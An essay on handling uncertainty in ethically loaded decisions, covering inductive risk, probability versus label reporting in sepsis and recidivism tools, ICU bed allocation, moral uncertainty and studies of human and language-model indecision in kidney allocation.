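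The formula can give a misleading result when a model's probability is split between two tens digits. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 89 or 90, and writes 90. The tens digit contributes 85 and the units digit 0, so the formula gives 85%, which is lower than either number. Merdjanovska and colleagues treat the two digits as independent because model providers reveal the units probabilities only for the tens digit the model actually wrote.

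AI forecasters, like ordinary human ones, may do better with limits on how extreme their figures can be. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting tournaments for AI systems, reports that among winning systems in autumn 2025, setting a maximum and minimum for forecasts was the practice most strongly associated with a better result. The correlation was 0.48, though the builders who set limits may also have been more careful in other ways. In a hospital, such limits could hide differences that affect treatment. If an assistant could never go below 5%, it would give the same figure for a patient with a 1% risk of sepsis as for one with a 4% risk. This wouldn't matter if the treatment threshold were 10%, but for a disease that justifies treatment at 2%, both patients would be treated even though the first one's risk is below the threshold.

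## Uncertainty in ethically loaded decisions

The 10% treatment threshold for sepsis is based on the partly moral judgment that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. People who disagree about that judgment can reach different decisions from the same evidence.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Rudner (1953) had already made the underlying argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug didn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient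 than that a batch of belt buckles wasn't defective.

One reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine whose tested sample contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't mention either. A scientist who declares the batch safe is therefore guessing how people will use it, which they can avoid by giving a probability and letting each user apply their own threshold.

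Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 12%, and so still makes a value judgment. This argument seems hasty, because having a credence of 12% isn't the same as accepting a further claim about that credence. A figure that is off by a percentage point also usually does less harm than a wrong verdict.

A better argument is that inductive risk also arises in the work that produces the figure. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds it in the choice of method, the description of the data and their interpretation, as well as in the final verdict. In one of Douglas's examples, researchers test whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. They compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and choose how large a difference must be before they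 attribute it to the chemical. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and changing the standard can't reduce both errors in the same experiment. Officials who receive only the conclusion can't adjust for the standard the researchers chose.

### Values inside labels and inside numbers

Suppose sepsis software prints "high risk" for any patient whose estimated risk of sepsis is above 10%. The label includes a judgment about how to weigh missed cases against needless treatment. A clinician who weighs them differently can apply another threshold if the software shows a number such as "12%", but not if it shows only the label.

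A model's estimate that a patient has a 12% chance of sepsis depends on choices its developers made. If they used a strict definition of sepsis, they counted some mild cases as healthy, and the model gives patients lower probabilities. They also chose which hospitals' records to train on and which errors to penalise most. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that machine-learning systems always involve such trade-offs, and that these can affect some groups of people more than others. A hospital therefore needs a record of these choices along with the probability.

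A label can also leave out most of the danger. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) criticises medical AI that reports only the most likely category. Suppose a system considers a patient's disease 50% likely to be mild, 30% moderate and 20% severe, and the death rates for the three are 1%, 5% and 30%. The label "mild" suggests a 1% risk of death, but the patient's risk is:

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 8\%$$

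Three-quarters of that risk comes from the least likely category. A patient with equal chances of mild and moderate disease could get the same label with a risk of only 3%. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve this, because accuracy doesn't depend on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. The paper recommends selecting models with proper scoring rules and checking the resulting risks against what happens to patients.

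### One bed and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. An AI system predicts that the bed would raise patient A's chance of survival by 0.62 and patient B's by 0.58. Each estimate is uncertain by 0.05.

The ranking can still be useful even though the ranges overlap. If 0.05 is a standard deviation and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, there is a 71% chance that A would benefit more. If 0.05 is the margin of a 95% interval, the chance is 87%. The chance also rises if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, as they might when one model produces both estimates. For example, it is 90% with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors. "Uncertain by 0.05" is therefore too vague for the hospital to judge how far to trust the ranking.

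The hospital could rank the patients by score, treat them as tied and draw lots, or refer the case to a clinical team. Under the first set of assumptions, these are the results for 100 such pairs:

| Policy | Extra survivors per 100 beds | Patient B's chance of the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by score | 62 | 0% |
| Draw lots | 60 | 50% |
| Refer to a team that always identifies who would benefit more | 63.3 | 29% |

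Drawing lots saves two fewer lives per 100 beds than ranking, but it gives both patients an equal chance, which matters most when the same people keep losing. If a chronic illness lowers every score by 0.04, ranking always gives the bed to an otherwise similar patient without the illness, while a lottery does so half the time. If the model underestimates patients with the illness by that much, the two patients are actually tied and the lottery loses no lives.

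A lottery also needs a rule for what counts as a tie. Suppose the hospital treats any gap below 0.05 as a tie. Patient A, at 0.62, ties with patient B, at 0.58, and B ties with a third patient, at 0.54. But A ranks above the third patient, so the rule doesn't determine who should enter the draw.

If the hospital used verbal labels, the cut-off for "high benefit" would determine how the bed is allocated without anyone noticing. At 0.60, only A qualifies and gets the bed, while at 0.55 both patients qualify and the hospital draws lots. Whoever set the cut-off, perhaps years earlier, would have decided whether B gets a chance. Using ranges would not settle the choice, since two of the five decision rules for imprecise probabilities select A and three allow either patient.

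Even if the team never made a mistake, referring the case would save only about 1.3 more people per 100 beds than ranking. If the delay from the team's discussion caused more deaths than that, fewer people would survive than with ranking. The better reasons to refer the case are ones the score doesn't cover. The team can ask what the patients want, find out whether another hospital has a bed, and consider whether anything besides survival should count. It can also answer to the family of the patient who doesn't get the bed.

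The hospital should decide whether saving two more lives per 100 beds matters more than giving every patient an equal chance, and it should do so before any particular patients are waiting. Exact estimates show the hospital what it would give up with its choice, but the choice is still a moral judgment.

### Risk labels in criminal justice

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. An evaluator can present the same score as a category ("high risk"), a comparison with other offenders, or a rate ("30% reoffended in 5 years").

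*The case against categorical risk estimates* reports that judges and practitioners prefer risk categories, but argues against them because there is no consensus about what level of risk counts as "high". One judge could take "high" to mean 20% and another 70%. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* adds that similar tools may put the same person in different categories. It also warns that people don't always understand recidivism rates and other numerical measures.

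Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that many evaluators avoid probabilities because they doubt that research supports specific figures and fear that the apparent precision could mislead a court. This is a good reason to avoid a figure like "31.7%", but a verbal category based on the same research is no better supported, and the weakness is harder to see without a number.

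The format of a risk estimate also affects lay readers. In an experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Juror ratings of risk appear dependent upon communication format*, 211 people reporting for jury duty read about a sexual offender who had scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a risk assessment tool. They saw the score expressed as a category, a relative risk or a recidivism rate. Whether people rated the high scorer as riskier than the low scorer depended on the format, and those who saw categories did. Categories may therefore help jurors notice a difference between offenders, but jurors may still misjudge its size, because "low" and "high" sound far apart even when the recidivism rates are close.

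Turning probabilities into labels can also create a dispute about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. It counted scores of 5 and above as high risk, and found that Black defendants who weren't rearrested had received high scores more often than white defendants who weren't. The tool's makers replied that each score corresponded to the same rearrest rate for both groups. Both claims can be true, as an invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows:

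| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People given a 20% risk | 600 | 400 |
| People given a 60% risk | 400 | 600 |
| People not rearrested | 640 | 560 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had been given 60% | 25% | 43% |

The percentages are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But if a court calls 60% "high risk" and detains everyone with that label, it wrongly detains a much larger share of the second group's harmless members. Giving judges percentages wouldn't prevent this, because a judge who detains everyone above 50% gets the same result. The percentages would only make it clear that the judge chose the cut-off. They may also mislead because they predict arrests. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, an accurate prediction of arrest exaggerates that group's risk of offending.

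### What a group rate says about one person

A 30% reoffending rate among people with a certain score describes a group, but a judge has to decide about one person. The rate would be the same if everyone in the group had a 30% chance of reoffending, or if 30 in every 100 were bound to reoffend and the rest were bound not to. The judge can't tell from the score alone which is true or, in the second case, whether the defendant is one of the 30.

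With more data, a court can estimate a group's reoffending rate more precisely, but it learns almost nothing more about the individual defendant. A rate of 30% based on 100 past offenders has a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%, and with 10,000 offenders the interval shrinks to 29% to 31%. The defendant also belongs to other groups, such as people of the same age or people who have completed treatment, and each group has its own rate.

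Even so, 30% is a reasonable credence for a judge who knows only the score, and ignoring it could mean relying on a worse guess. The judge should revise it in light of relevant information that the tool didn't use. The label "high-risk offender" makes the need for revision harder to remember, because it sounds like a description of the person's character.

Some philosophers think that a belief based on group statistics can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) considers whether an AI's prediction could do the same. In one of its examples, COMPAS gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours a score of 8, and a white man whose record included two armed robberies a score of 3. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score itself wronged the woman. One thinks it did, but the other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody learns of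 the score or acts on it. The disagreement matters less in court, because a judge who sees the score is likely to act on it.

### Owning a probability

A judge or doctor who acts on a probability is responsible for the decision. *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* (Bird, Williamson and Leonelli, 2023) argues that such decisions are justifiable only if the person making them can own the probabilities involved. Following decision theory, it requires every probability to come from "you or an expert you trust".

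One argument is that people who act on an AI system's uncertainty adopt it as their own. To act responsibly, they need to know what the probabilities mean, and only the modellers can tell them. But the modellers often don't fully understand the probabilities themselves.

Bird and colleagues describe two neural networks that have the same structure but whose probabilities mean different things. Developers fit the first by finding the settings that make the training data most probable. If it gives a patient a 12% risk of sepsis, that is broadly an estimate of how often people with identical recorded features have sepsis. Developers of the second start with their own beliefs about the settings and update them on the data, so its 12% expresses the developers' uncertainty. A doctor could easily mistake the second figure for a measured frequency. Developers could also train a network simply to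 sort past patients correctly. Their scoring method would then reflect a judgment about which mistakes matter, and anyone using the network would be assuming that new patients resemble the old ones.

Percentages stated by a language model are harder to take responsibility for, because no developer judged that a particular patient has a 12% risk. Replacing the number with a phrase doesn't help much. A doctor may feel more comfortable adopting "unlikely" because it commits them to less, but they are then responsible for a belief without knowing what probability it stands for.

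The requirement could be too demanding. Doctors rely on laboratory machines whose workings they couldn't explain, and a system with a good record on a hospital's own patients could arguably count as a trusted expert. A good record seems enough for routine cases, but it isn't enough when circumstances change and the record no longer applies. Bird and colleagues test their approach on such a case, from December 2021, when British ministers were getting advice based on several rival models of how Omicron, then a new COVID-19 variant, would spread.

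Their approach extends an existing method for combining several models, each of which could reasonably represent the modeller's judgment. Mathematically, all the methods of this kind that they know of give each model a weight. Suppose three sepsis models give a patient risks of 8%, 12% and 19%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined risk is:

$$0.5 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times 12\% + 0.2 \times 19\% = 11.4\%$$

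The combined estimate of 11.4% is above the 10% threshold, although the estimate from the model with the most weight is below it. A doctor who treats the patient on this basis must also be able to defend the weights. The three separate estimates would help the doctor more than 11.4% alone, because they would show that the decision depends on which model to trust.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Some researchers build moral reasoning into software explicitly. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the system evaluates each choice in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. The system accepts exact probabilities as well as the phrases in Kent's table.

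Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. The procedure recommends the coin toss because someone who loses it can still defend having taken a good chance of something much better than an apple, while someone who takes the apple has to admit to having passed up that chance.

The software works in four steps:

1. It lists the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
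2. It compares each outcome with every outcome of the other actions and asks whether it is worse according to some moral principle.
3. If so, it asks whether the action also had worse prospects beforehand. Only if both answers are yes does it count the outcome as one the system couldn't defend.
4. It chooses an action whose outcomes are all defensible. If there is none, it chooses the action with the highest total probability of a defensible outcome.

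Kolker and colleagues test it on a university library system. A student who has left revision until the night before a test asks for help, and the system has identified the most useful book from other students' borrowing records. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out how the system used their data.

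Recommending the book gives the student a 54% chance of passing, against 30% otherwise. If passing is worth 1 point and discovery subtracts 1 point, recommending scores 0.49 and not recommending scores 0.30. If discovery subtracts 5 points, recommending scores only 0.29, so not recommending is better. With a single scale of value, the procedure picks the same action as maximising expected value. Its advantage is that it can also include rules, such as a ban on misusing personal data, and explain its choice as a reply to a complaint.

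The paper's example uses exact probabilities, but Kent's phrases can replace them. The chance that the student uses the book becomes "about even" (40% to 60%), passing with the book "probable" (63% to 87%), passing without it "probably not" (20% to 40%), and discovery "almost certainly not" (2% to 12%). If the system keeps the full ranges, it gets these results:

| What matters | Exact probabilities | Kent's phrases |
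|---|---|---|
| Only passing | Recommend | Recommend |
| Passing (+1) and discovery (−1) | Recommend | Recommend, except near the extremes of the ranges |
| Passing (+1) and discovery (−5) | Don't recommend | Undecided |
| Passing (+1), with misuse of data forbidden | Don't recommend | Don't recommend |

Using phrases instead of exact probabilities does no harm when one option is clearly better or certain to break a rule, but it is a serious problem when the system has to trade one value against another. With exact probabilities, the decision changes once discovery is 4.8 times as bad as passing is good. With the phrases, that threshold could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 20 times. Using the middle of each range would give an answer, but it would be based on probabilities that nobody had estimated. Kent's bands also leave gaps, so a 15% chance of discovery has no phrase.

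The procedure can avoid this kind of trade-off by ranking some values as immeasurably more important than others. Phrases then work well, but only because the size of the probability no longer matters. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that the more important value takes priority however unlikely it is to be at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of discovery would be enough to stop the library from helping the student.

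### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

The hospital in the bed example doesn't know exactly how much each patient would benefit. This is uncertainty about facts, and better tests or more records could reduce it. The hospital may also be unsure whether one patient's longer wait, or the number of children who depend on the other, should count, and medical tests can't settle that question.

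Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) separate moral from factual uncertainty in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which considers whether some AI systems might soon matter morally for their own sake. One of their arguments has a moral premise, that being conscious is enough to matter morally, and two factual premises, that certain kinds of computation are enough for consciousness and that some AI systems will soon perform them. They argue there is a realistic possibility that all three premises are true.

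For example, someone could assign a credence of 80% to the moral premise, 25% to the link between computation and consciousness, and 50% to the arrival of such systems. If each of these invented figures assumes that the earlier premises are true, the chance that all three hold is 10%. Separating the premises helps show what could change each figure. Neuroscience could change the second and engineering the third, but the first depends on moral argument.

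Long and colleagues recommend that AI companies develop ways to estimate the probability that particular systems matter morally, mainly because mistakes in both directions could do grave harm. Companies could neglect vast numbers of beings that can suffer, or people could make sacrifices for machines that feel nothing. Erring on the side of caution may be enough when one mistake is much worse than the other, but when both are serious, a sensible response depends on how likely each one is. Yet they state their own conclusion in words, as a "realistic, non-negligible" chance, which some readers could take as 1% and others as 40%.

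Extending this approach to whole moral theories is more controversial. Suppose the hospital's ethicist is 70% confident that only survival should count, and 30% confident that the bed should go to patient B, who has waited longer. On the first view, A's claim is stronger by 0.04. To calculate an expected value, the ethicist has to measure B's claim in the same units. If waiting longer is worth as much as a 0.05 gain in survival, A wins by 0.028 to 0.015. If it is worth 0.10, B wins by 0.030 to 0.028. The answer depends on this exchange rate, which neither theory specifies. The problem is worse when one theory scores each action and another only permits or forbids it. Kolker and colleagues describe how this difference caused problems for an attempt to let theories vote on actions.

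Assigning credences to moral theories faces other objections. Nobody can check whether theories held with 70% confidence turn out to be right 70% of the time, so these credences can never pass the test for informative digits. A theory with very high stakes can also dominate the calculation. Even with a credence of only 1%, it determines the result if an action is 1,000 times as bad under that theory as it is good under the others. And someone who thinks there are no moral facts may deny that a credence in a moral theory is about anything.

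Defenders of assigning credences to moral theories can reply that refusing to do so doesn't avoid the problem. A hospital that ranks patients only by expected survival acts as if it were certain that nothing else matters. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks relying on one theory is neutral, but it doesn't show how to compare value between theories or whether a credence of 70% is more accurate than one of 60%.

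A more modest use of numbers is to calculate how confident someone would have to be for the decision to change. If waiting longer is worth 0.05, B should get the bed only if the credence in the second view is above 44%. The members of an ethics committee could agree that their credence is below 44% without agreeing on a figure. They could also repeat the calculation with other exchange rates to see whether the decision depends on a value they can't justify.

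### When people are undecided

People often don't want to choose when a decision is ethically loaded. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, based on age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 30% of their answers.

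If choosing the coin meant that the patients seemed equal, people forced to choose should split evenly. The results don't fit this:

| How to count the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin flips counted as half a vote each | 77% |
| Coin flips left out | 89% |

For the group that could flip a coin to match the group that had to choose who got the kidney, about 71% of the coin flips would have to become votes for the more popular patient. Many people who prefer a coin flip therefore lean towards one patient but don't want to act on it. McElfresh and colleagues report that when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin if they could. An AI system trained only on forced choices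 would learn to deny a patient a kidney for having one more drink a week than another patient.

People also have different reasons for being undecided. In a second study, the researchers compared several explanations for the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The patients being too similar best explained the answers of 29 people, and both patients being highly deserving best explained the answers of 22. A hedge such as "it's a close call" describes only the first group's indecision.

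Language models seldom show this kind of hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini et al., 2025) gave similar choices to models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This difference is weak evidence because it compares many people with repeated answers from one model, and a single person might also answer consistently. The models also chose to flip a coin much less often than people who had the same option, which is better evidence. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference for most models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

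Giving a percentage doesn't necessarily make a model's uncertainty clear. If a model is asked which of two patients should get a kidney and writes "70% for patient A", it could mean that 70% of people would choose A, that the model is 70% confident A is the right choice, or that A should have a 70% chance of winning a lottery for the kidney. The first describes public opinion, the second might justify giving it to A, and the third calls for drawing lots. The model has to specify which one it is reporting.

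It isn't clear that AI should copy people's indecision. Some people may flip a coin because it is fair, others to avoid responsibility. Referring cases to people doesn't guarantee a settled judgment. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds during the interview. Still, 17 wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight.

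Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting new decisions from 45% to 66% (Qwen-3-14B). The models also began to choose the coin, which they had never done before, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. If a hospital used such a model to decide which cases to refer to its ethics committee, it would refer many cases that people find easy and hold back most of the cases they find hard.
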